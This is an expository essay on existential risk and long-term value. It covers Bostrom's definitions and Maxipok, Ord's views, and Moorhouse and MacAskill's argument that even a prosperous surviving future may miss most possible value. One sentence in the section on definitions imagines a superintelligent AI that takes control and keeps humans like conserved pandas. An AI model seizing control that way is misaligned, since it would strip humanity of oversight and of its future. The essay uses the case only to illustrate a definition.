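# Whether technology can bring about an ideal future, and whether trying to reach one endangers humanity

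## The three questions and the terms needed to ask them

Philosophers who study the long-term future ask how long humanity could last, how good life could become in that time, and how technology is likely to affect both. In *The Precipice*, a book about the dangers to humanity's future, Ord (2020) puts the age of the human species at about two hundred thousand years. He expects the Earth to stay habitable for hundreds of millions more, and thinks humanity could last trillions of years if people learn to settle other worlds. He thinks that is enough time to end disease, poverty and injustice for good. But the technological progress that makes such a future conceivable has also, within the last century, given humanity the power to destroy itself.

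Arguments on this subject often treat three questions as one. The first is whether technology can bring about an ideal future, or something close to one, which depends on what is physically possible and on what makes a life or a society good. The second is whether permanently falling short of the best future humanity could have had would be a loss on the scale of extinction, even if everyone in the lesser future were content. The third is whether humanity can avoid the risks of pursuing a great future, given that the tools, and perhaps the ideal itself, can do enormous damage.

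Answering any one of these questions leaves the other two open. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Someone might be sure that technology would have made those lives far better, yet deny that a billion years of decent lives would be nearly as bad as extinction. Someone else might think that technology could never have produced an ideal society, because people lacked moral insight, yet consider the loss of that ideal as bad as extinction. Neither view settles whether developing the technology would have carried a serious chance of killing everyone. The answers do affect one another when someone has to decide what to do, because a person who thinks missing the ideal is as bad as extinction has a reason to accept more danger to reach it.

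### Existential risk and humanity's potential

Most of the vocabulary comes from one side of the argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Cremer and Kemp think the field has relied far too heavily on his ideas, but they still call his definitions canonical.

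The word "permanently" in the definition excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, so Bostrom does not count a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, though it would be horrific. He judges "risk" by the best estimate available at the time. He therefore counts the first atomic explosion, because some people feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

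In a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom reworded the definition. An existential risk became one that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", or else the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" is there because everything ends. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the heat death of the universe will finish humanity off eventually, and that an extinction as late as thermodynamics permits is no catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. (Bostrom had made much the same point in 2002 without putting it into the definition.)

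"Desirable" matters more, because it makes the definition depend on a value judgement. Bostrom had already discussed an extreme case in 2002, involving a posthuman society, one whose people have used technology to greatly enhance their minds, bodies and lifespans. He left open whether a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive. If it does, then even a smooth arrival at a posthuman society eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would have died first, barring a breakthrough in life extension or the wide use of cryonic preservation.

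The 2013 article also sorts existential risks into four classes, which Cremer and Kemp restate. The 2002 paper has four roughly corresponding classes, with more colourful names and more vivid examples.

| Class (2013) | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 | An example from 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Humankind dies out before it reaches technological maturity | Bang | Someone releases self-replicating nanoscale robots that destroy the biosphere |
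| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because it collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off | Crunch | Civilisation falls after using up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in an irredeemably flawed form | Shriek | A stable, intolerant world government allows only a small part of the good things then possible |
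| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity and then ruins its prospects before fulfilling them | Whimper | A race to colonise space rewards whoever spends everything on further colonisation |

The 2002 classes match the later ones only loosely because they depend on whether humanity becomes posthuman, while the later ones depend on whether it reaches technological maturity. Bostrom defines technological maturity as a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. This describes what a civilisation can do, not whether it does good, so the class of flawed realisation covers civilisations that reach maturity and waste it.

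But a civilisation that never reaches technological maturity counts as a failure, however pleasant it is. The billion sustainable years therefore belong in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom's definition alone does not commit him to that, because two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. It does commit him to calling both existential catastrophes, and whether it should is a separate dispute.

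Ord gives a shorter definition, in which an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. Greaves regards this as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's 2013 wording. Ord doesn't need to mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something close to Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life". He describes losing this potential as getting locked into "a bad set of futures", and names extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. He deliberately does not define how the set of futures open to humanity determines its potential. The simplest reading is that potential depends on how good the best of those futures are. Greaves finds this inadequate because a global dictatorship with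 a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave the best future still possible. She would rather use expected value.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared the definitions, quotes Ord as deliberately leaving vague how much potential must be lost. He says only that the greater part must be gone and very little must remain. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present condition, then on Ord's account merely freezing that condition in place would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may already have ruined the child's prospects.

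Convergence Analysis also complains, with some justification, that writers often use "existential risk" to mean the catastrophe itself, or only the risk of extinction. An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes control, produces a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans conserve giant pandas. The species' disappearance would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe either. Greaves sees no cause for alarm if it disappears merely because humans evolve into another species with the same capacities for intelligence and feeling.

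### Comparing the value of futures

Nobody knows which future will come about, so comparisons in this literature usually use expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from these weapons over the century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian rule, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

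If extinction has a value of 0 and survival without the world government has a value of 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100, or 99. Accepting it guarantees survival, but with a value of only 95. Accepting is therefore the worse choice, even though Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, favours it. This result depends on the size of the permanent loss, which is 5% here. If the loss were half a percent, accepting the world government would have the higher expected value, at 99.5.

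But what could it mean for one future to be 95% as good as another, or half as good? Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, get their numbers from gambles. Take a future F and a much better one, which they call eutopia. Now compare F for certain with a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction. If the coin toss is the better of the two, then eutopia is more than twice as good as F. The arithmetic is simple. With extinction at zero, the coin toss is worth half of eutopia's value, so

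½ × V(eutopia) > V(F), and therefore V(eutopia) > 2 × V(F).

The fraction depends on the odds. For example, if getting F for certain is as good as a 30% chance of eutopia and a 70% chance of extinction, then F has 30% of eutopia's value.

Setting the zero at extinction is a convenient choice. Greaves similarly equates the value of humanity's future with the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Assuming a painless extinction excludes the suffering of the dying from the calculation. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

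A reader may reject the coin toss between eutopia and extinction because it seems reckless to stake everyone's existence on it. If she is right that the certain future is better, the method gives that future more than half of eutopia's value. The values therefore already include caution about extinction, so it is not considered separately later. This makes it a strong claim that some pleasant future has less than half the value of eutopia, since anyone who makes it must also accept that a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction would be better than that pleasant future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this claim about many futures that look wonderful, and they admit that it is not intuitively obvious. They also grant that value cannot be quantified at all on some reasonable moral views, though they think a wide variety of views can be represented this way, including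 views on which consequences are not all that matters.

They define three benchmarks on this scale. A best feasible future is the one humanity would achieve at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

The top benchmark depends on probability as well as physics. It is set at the 99.99th percentile, which leaves a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a better outcome, so "best feasible" does not mean "best possible". A discovery that made very good outcomes more likely would raise the benchmark against which the others are measured. The lower benchmarks are chosen for convenience. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that there is nothing magical about 50%, and that going from 10% to 20% of eutopia's value is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%.

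The benchmarks make the question about the permanent gap more precise. A future with 95% of the value of a best feasible one loses far less than extinction would, while a future with 5% loses nearly as much. How serious the gap is therefore depends on where a peaceful and prosperous future would fall on the scale, and that depends on what one thinks makes a future good.

Moral views on this diverge most sharply over population size. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone in it. If one world has ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 50 on some scale, and another has a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each, the totals are 500 billion and 1,000 billion, so the larger, less happy world is better. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above some positive level adds value, and wellbeing below it subtracts value. With the level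 at 8, the smaller world has a value of 420 billion and the larger one 200 billion, so the smaller world is better. Variable-value views combine the total with the average and could rank either world higher.

On the total view, the size of a future matters enormously. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a galaxy of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a future that never leaves the solar system, in which case a happy and sustainable Earth would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. Greaves observes that the total view is also the most natural basis for thinking that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She finds it less clear what follows from views on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody.

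Ord holds that if humanity gets through its present period of danger, it can in time create a future of astonishing value. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that humanity could survive, grow rich and give nearly everyone most of what they want for themselves, yet still miss most of the value it could have achieved, because only a narrow range of futures contains it. Cremer and Kemp hold that the "techno-utopian approach", which measures catastrophe against a vast technological future, is itself dangerous because it carries a high response risk, meaning that the measures it leads people to take against catastrophe could do more harm than good.

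## The case that survival comes first and a vast future can follow

Bostrom and Ord both expect that technology could make the long-term future far better than the present, and both want humanity to make sure it will survive before it tries to reach that future quickly. It isn't obvious why people who expect such a good future should be patient, and Bostrom begins his own argument for patience with a reason to hurry.

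### The cost of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the energy that stars now give off without benefiting anyone. A civilisation able to settle other star systems could use that energy to support people with good lives, and those potential lives are lost for as long as settlement is delayed. Bostrom cautiously estimates that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, assuming biological humans living around ordinary stars. If minds can run on computers, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second. He attaches little importance to the exact numbers, as long as they are huge.

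He also assumes that these lives would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption. People commonly think that most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation capable of settling a supercluster could probably provide the minimum conditions for a decent life.

On these figures, speeding up technology looks like the best thing anyone could do. Someone who brought space settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, and few other good causes could do nearly as much good. This should trouble utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Bostrom thinks it applies equally to someone who values noble character, meaningful relationships or the appreciation of beauty, provided she doesn't count one person's good for less because many others are also doing well, or because it comes later. She can relax these conditions a little. If she values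 diversity, for instance, and thinks a growing population adds less and less of it, the argument still works as long as some other significant part of what she values keeps growing with the population.

But the case for speed leaves out the possibility that humanity never settles space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Suppose that the opportunity lasts a billion years and that each year of it is worth the same. A delay of ten million years then loses

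10 million ÷ 1,000 million = 1% of the total.

Suppose the delay raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%. Humanity would then be certain to get 99% of the opportunity, which has the same expected value as a 99% chance of getting all of it without the delay. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of ten million years. If survival is less likely to begin with, the same gain justifies a slightly longer delay, about 12.3 million years for going from 80% to 81%. Bostrom's own figure for one percentage point is "over 10 million years".

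The delays people argue about are far shorter. A ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of a billion-year opportunity, so it would make up for that loss if it raised the chance of survival by one in a hundred million.

Treating every year as worth the same is a simplification, because the universe is expanding and galaxies pass out of reach every year. Ord concludes that this shouldn't push humanity into "a grand strategy of haste", since each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of what humanity could achieve. At that rate, losing 1% would take roughly fifty million years. His estimate of the loss from waiting is smaller than the one based on the round numbers above.

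The calculation compares what is lost by delay with the safety gained, so a delay that adds no safety is a loss, though a small one. If some new technology made extinction less likely, the same reasoning would favour having it sooner.

Bostrom's title refers to the value lost through delay, but writers who cite the paper often mean the much larger loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly. *Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on the term, suggests calling this second loss "astronomical stakes". The distinction is useful because the loss from delay is a reason for haste, while the loss from failure is a reason for caution.

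### Maxipok

In 2003 Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians. Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he turned this into Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. The rule sets no deadline for the good future, so one that starts in ten thousand years satisfies it as well as one that starts in a hundred. This is reasonable if the delay arithmetic is right.

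He supports it with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

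Bostrom shows that this reasoning yields enormous numbers even without space travel. If a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶). So a reader who thinks humans will never settle space can still accept most of the case for preventing extinction.

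Bostrom says that Maxipok is "at best" a rule of thumb. He intends it for people acting out of an impersonal concern for humankind, and he accepts that there are other moral ends. He offers the rule because few people give their time or money without restricting whom it helps, and he doesn't want it spent on projects where it achieves much less than it could.

Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, a rule of extreme caution that tells people to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Nobody can rule out extinction altogether, so the worst outcome of every action includes it, and maximin would have people do whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near. Bostrom points out that this means everyone should start partying. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it depends on how probable extinction is, and people can change that probability.

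### How good the future could be

Counting lives leaves out how good each of them could be. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) is a short piece of fiction on this subject, in which a possible future self writes to a present-day human. The narrator begins with the reader's own best moments, such as a night of good conversation or a triumph shared with friends, when life briefly seemed far better than usual. These moments fade within the hour, and the narrator thinks they give only a hint of how good life could be.

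To get there, humans must make three changes. They must secure life, first by defeating the causes of early death and ageing, and eventually by moving their minds to something more durable than a body. The narrator regards any death before the heat death of the universe as premature, if the life is good. Humans must also expand their cognition, both to find their way and because a larger mind is valuable in itself. And they must raise their wellbeing by removing the sources of suffering in the brain and making room for pleasures no human has felt. The narrator doesn't think that meditation, wishful thinking or an act of parliament can do this, and urges "a reconfigured physical situation through technology".

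The best argument in the letter is that humans may lack faculties that would open up other goods, just as a person with no ear for music would have no idea what was missing. This is a good reason not to treat present human experience as the limit. It is much weaker evidence that the higher goods exist, since the letter's imaginary writer can only assert that they do.

The letter also warns that emotions have functions, so removing suffering carelessly may damage the capacity for wellbeing too. The narrator recommends going easy on "paradise-engineering" until people have the wisdom to do it well. The narrator offers no blueprint or timetable, denies that utopia is a place or a form of social organisation, and fears that pursuing it will bring out the worst in people. But the narrator also describes guilt in utopia as the knowledge "that we could have created Utopia sooner". This regret is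 in tension with an argument that ranks safety so far above speed, although it makes sense from the point of view of everyone who died waiting.

Ord's picture is less exotic. The closing chapter of *The Precipice* considers humanity's potential in terms of duration, scale and quality, and he uses much the same headings in a piece for the website Edge, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*. There he explains that the vision of a vast and wonderful future inspires him to think carefully about risk, and he asks what only the present generation or its children can do to protect that future. Unlike the letter's narrator, he gives a good deal of attention to justice. In an excerpt from the book, published as *The Long Reflection* (2020), he argues that persecution and intolerance have clearly declined over the centuries and that freedom and political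 equality have grown. He adds that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go, and he counts the treatment of billions of animals in the modern meat industry among the remaining injustices. He would leave the choice of a final aim to a later period of reflection.

### Why stopping for good counts as a catastrophe

If these pictures are even roughly right, a society that permanently stops developing technology gives up a great deal, however content its members are. Bostrom lists some of what a technologically mature civilisation could presumably do: settle space with self-replicating probes, modify human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run copies of human brains or wholly artificial minds. A society that never reaches maturity may never do any of this, so Bostrom considers permanent stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction. He adds that permanently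 ruling out a transformation of human biological nature may itself be an existential catastrophe.

On the total view, his estimates heavily favour spreading through the universe over staying on Earth. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ life-years in total. One of his lower bounds for biological humans across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ life-years, so the Earthbound civilisation would get one part in ten thousand trillion of that. This reasoning underlies the judgement that Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find strange, and it depends heavily on adding up lives. Someone who cares only about how good the average life is would need to know how much better than ordinary happiness the lives in the letter would be, which nobody can say.

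Stagnation would be a catastrophe only if it were permanent. A civilisation that stopped developing for ten thousand years and then resumed would lose only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year opportunity. Bostrom therefore wants to revise the ideal of sustainability so that humanity aims for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state. In his view, a society could stay at one stage of development for a very long time, as long as it kept the ability to develop further.

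### What the argument assumes

The survival-first view depends on four assumptions: that additional happy lives add value, that the future will be good on balance, that humanity can lower the risk and keep it low, and that a civilisation which survives will tend towards a good outcome. Someone can accept every calculation above and still reject any of these assumptions.

Ranking safety above speed depends heavily on the assumption about additional lives. Bostrom considers people who reject it and hold a "person-affecting" view, on which the people who matter are those alive now and those who will exist whatever anyone does. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. Bostrom estimates the loss at about forty years for each of the six billion people alive in 2003, which would be a terrible disaster but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing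 extinction would be very important, but not more important than everything else.

This changes if some people now alive could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, perhaps because someone finds a way to halt ageing. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below 1%. The benefit to those people might be astronomically large, although he admits that this isn't certain. Beyond a certain point extra wealth does little for anyone today, and the same might be true of longer lives and greater minds. If it isn't, a person-affecting utilitarian has a much stronger reason to prevent extinction. But she also has a strong reason to want technology quickly, because otherwise the people she cares about will die of old age first. She has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of delay, while someone who holds the total view should always choose safety over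 speed.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead has remarked that a version of the argument needs no assumption about the value of creating extra people. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* argues this way, by analogy with conservation work. If humanity survives into the distant future, it is important that things go well for the people who live then, and the more of them there are likely to be, the more important it is. That seems right, and it assumes much less than the total view. But it takes survival as given, so it supports improving the long-term future but doesn't show that an empty future would be a loss.

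The case for putting survival first depends on the future being good on balance. If the expected value of humanity's future were negative, raising the chance of survival would make things worse, on the same enormous scale. Bostrom's point about minimum conditions and Ord's reading of history give some reassurance. Still, a few centuries of progress are weak evidence about the next billion years, and in Ord's own example of the meat industry, a wealthy, technically capable society inflicts suffering on billions of animals.

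The argument assumes that humanity can reach lasting safety. Bostrom reports that people who have studied existential risk typically estimate the total for this century at 10–20%, though he warns that such figures are very subjective. If the risk stayed at 10% in every century, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries, so surviving this one would secure only a short future. Ord thinks that the present danger is exceptional and can be ended. In *The Precipice* he argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, that this is unsustainable, and that over the next few centuries humanity must become "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again". If he is wrong that the danger can be ended, the large numbers in the argument no longer apply.

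### Bostrom on the limits of Maxipok

Bostrom addressed the remaining assumption, that a surviving civilisation will tend towards a good outcome, in a 2013 reply to Beckstead. Beckstead had argued that smaller changes in values, laws or institutions might also last into the distant future, so preventing catastrophe might not be the best way to improve it. Bostrom partly agreed, writing in a passage quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk* that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. The concept is less useful the more evenly futures are spread between the two, and people would then need a more complicated calculation, like the one for the world government that removes a risk of extinction but permanently lowers the value of civilisation.

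Bostrom gave two reasons to think that futures do divide in this way. The first is that extinction is plainly all or nothing. The second is that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would keep improving until they were close to the best they could be. *Beyond Existential Risk* interprets this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve something like 90%. A great deal depends on this second reason, but Bostrom presented it as a thought that people have and didn't argue for it.

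In the same reply, he also granted that reducing the probability of futures worse than extinction is obviously important, and that factors such as humanity's values and its ability to cooperate may vary by degrees, with the quality of the outcome varying accordingly. He denied that Maxipok favours direct measures such as asteroid defence over indirect ones such as better institutions. He defended the rule by arguing that a more accurate principle would be less useful, since a philosopher can always retreat to "maximise expected good", which is hard to dispute but gives no guidance on what to do. He found it promising to aim for a future civilisation that people could trust to settle moral questions well where they have answers, and to find widely acceptable compromises where they don't.

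## The case that survival and wealth would not be enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that humanity, if it survives, is more likely to fall far short of the best it could be than to come close. They doubt Bostrom's idea, for which he gives no argument, that a good enough civilisation would keep improving until it came close.

If they are right, preventing extinction may not be the best way to improve the future. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series of essays that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, separates the chance that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all value from the value of the future if it does. He illustrates with a chance of 80% and a value of 10% of a best feasible future, figures close to his own views. Removing every risk to survival would then add

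0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the value of a best feasible future,

while making the surviving future as good as possible would add

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

This result depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. If survivors could expect 90% of the possible value, removing the risk would add 18 percentage points and perfecting the future only 8, so survival would again be the priority. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the low figure in two papers. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that few possible futures are very good, and its sequel argues that people will probably not aim for one accurately enough to reach it.

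### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they like, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and science advances without endangering anyone. Animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether this future would have even half the value of a best feasible one.

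Most people would surely say that it has much more than half, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think intuition is poor at noticing serious moral flaws. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Many moral outlooks also condemn the present world. Most religions hold that the majority of people follow the wrong faith, and opponents of abortion object to the more than 70 million abortions that take place each year. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year, whose suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

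These outlooks contradict one another, so they cannot all be right about what is catastrophic. They do show that a society can fail badly by a standard most of its members don't hold. But common-sense utopia has no slavery, poverty or factory farming, so the argument depends on there being flaws that would persist when everyone is rich and free.

One such flaw is size. On the total view, common-sense utopia is far too small to achieve much of the possible value. Its inhabitants would have no grounds for complaint, because adding more people would not make them better off. The length of lives could also matter. If each extra year adds less to a life than the one before, the total view favours many ordinary lifespans over a few very long ones. On a critical-level view, a future full of happy but very brief lives could be worse than nothing, because each life would contain too little wellbeing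 to reach the critical level.

Another problem is the treatment of digital beings, meaning minds that run on computers, which may come to vastly outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they now own software, these minds could be much worse off than they need to be, even if none of them suffers. If stopping the program kills the mind, there would be an enormous number of deaths, which matters if death is bad in itself. But if digital beings had full rights, including the vote, their fast-growing population would soon control society. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

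People could also act on a wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think that wellbeing consists of good experiences, others think it consists of getting what one wants, and "objective list" theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today, following any of these theories leads to much the same choices, because health, money and education help on all of them. The choices would be very different for a civilisation that could design minds from scratch. If it filled the future with beings in constant bliss who have no autonomy and never grow, an objective list theorist could consider that future almost worthless. Filling the future with friendship, striving and achievement instead would be a terrible waste of resources if only experience matters.

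Dividing up outer space could also go wrong. The first settlers may take nearly all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach. If the rule is first come, first served, a few people might own almost everything. If everyone gets an equal share but has little chance to trade it, much may go to people who waste it. Some environmentalists would object to any settlement, while people who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would see leaving space untouched as a great loss.

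Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible errors, including bans on the most valuable goods, too little diversity, and a mistaken preference for benefits that come sooner. The last can lead to very large losses. A society that discounts the future by 2% a year would accept one unit of benefit now in exchange for losing half a unit every year, starting in 250 years. Over a million years the losses add up to about half a million units, but the society would value them at about 0.16 of a unit.

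The list shows that almost any outcome would be bad according to some theory, but not that it would be bad according to the correct one. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they aren't assuming which answers are right, only that often no option is safe on most reasonable views. Their argument is most persuasive to someone unsure what makes a future good. Someone confident that population size is irrelevant can dismiss the first flaw, and with it the easiest argument that common-sense utopia falls far short.

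They also give a psychological reason to distrust the intuition. People often think one particular thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and find they want more. A society that reached common-sense utopia might similarly come to see how much better things could be. This seems weaker to me than the historical argument, because people who want more may have grown used to something wonderful and be underrating it.

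### Value as a product of factors

If a future's value comes from multiplying several factors, a single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If the third score were 0.9, the product would be 0.64.

The reason for multiplying is that some goods are worth little without others. A world of happy, free people who are all copies of one another may be far from ideal, and so may a diverse world of happy people with no freedom. They compare this to someone whose life would be excellent if she didn't have severe depression. Her wellbeing may be closer to the average person's than to what it would be without the depression.

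Their general model gives each factor an equal chance of falling anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, each averages one half, so the average product is

(½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03.

The chance of a product above one half is smaller still. The negative logarithm of each factor follows an exponential distribution, and adding five of these gives

P(product > ½) = 1 − ½ × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

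This comes to about 0.08%, or one future in 1,300. The chance of a mostly-great future is about eight times higher, at about 0.6%, because such a future needs only half the value of a best feasible future, not half the theoretical maximum. A best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, has a value of about 0.64 in this model, so a product of 0.32 is enough.

Whether the five factors are independent matters a great deal. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about suffering and population too, while a dogmatic society may get all of them wrong. If there is some probability that a common cause gives all five factors the same score, and they otherwise vary independently, then the correlation between any two factors equals that probability.

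| Correlation between factors | Average product | Chance of exceeding one half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.03 | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 6.5% |
| 1 (always equal) | 0.17 | 13% |

If the factors are perfectly correlated, their product is about 170 times as likely to exceed one half as it would be if they were independent, though it still falls short in 87% of futures. With a moderate correlation, the product exceeds one half occasionally rather than almost never.

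The assumption that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 is just as important. It makes a disastrous score as likely as an excellent one, which is pessimistic for a society that is already rich, free and peaceful. If each factor fell between 0.8 and 1 instead, the average product would be 0.59. And if strength in one area could make up for weakness in another, so that the scores should be averaged, half of all futures would exceed one half even with the original spread. The model explains well how a nearly perfect society could lose most of its value, but it gives little evidence that one would.

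### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore make a second argument, which goes through theories of value one type at a time. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best, and "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range. More precisely, they suppose that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are then very unlikely, with a chance of less than about 1%. (The five-factor model is fussy by this standard if the factors are independent, and isn't if their correlation is 0.5.)

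They start with unbounded theories, which set no limit on how much value a world can contain. The most plausible of these are linear: twice the resources can produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, which occupies much less than one galaxy, would achieve even less.

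Even a civilisation that used every galaxy might fall far short of an ideal future, because the best use of resources may produce much more value than almost any other. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many things, such as wealth and the popularity of books, have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which a few cases far exceed the rest. They think the same may be true of experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

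This evidence is weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that Russell and Dostoevsky were probably exaggerating, and we can infer little from a remembered ratio between two experiences about what vastly different minds could feel. But their argument doesn't require certainty. If there is a reasonable chance that the best uses are thousands of times better than ordinary ones, that possibility accounts for most of the expected value. On a linear view, scale alone already rules out nearly every future that stays near home, however good experiences can get.

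Linear views have the unattractive implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. One response is that value is bounded, so that beyond some point extra resources add less and less and the total never passes a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded theories are fussy too, even though bounded value seems to suit an easygoing view.

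Suppose first that the ceiling applies to the whole universe. The universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, so anything humanity does will change its total value only slightly. A curve is almost straight over such a small range, just as the ground in a garden looks flat although the Earth is round. So this theory behaves like a linear one for human purposes, and is fussy for the same reasons.

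The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. If that ceiling is low enough, one happy solar system might achieve most of the possible value. The result then depends on whether the theory limits total goods and total bads separately before combining them, or subtracts the bads from the goods first and limits the net total.

The separate and joint methods can rank the same two futures differently. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(x + 2), which approaches 1 as x grows, and x units of bad are worth −x/(x + 2). The first future has ten units of good and one of bad, and the second has five units of good and none of bad. The second is worth 5/7, or 0.71, on either method. On the separate method, the first is worth 10/12 − 1/3 = 0.50, so it is worse than the second. On the joint method, the unit of bad is subtracted from the ten units of good before the formula is applied,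 so the first is worth 9/11, or 0.82, and is better than the second.

The separate method becomes extremely strict at large scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars that humanity could affect, where one star system's worth of resources, or one part in 10²², goes to bad things. If one star system of good things is enough to get more than halfway to the upper limit on value, the same amount of bad things gets more than halfway to the lower limit. The civilisation therefore ends up with less than half the possible value, although almost everything in it is good. If bads count for more than goods, or have no limit, an even smaller amount of them is enough to have this effect.

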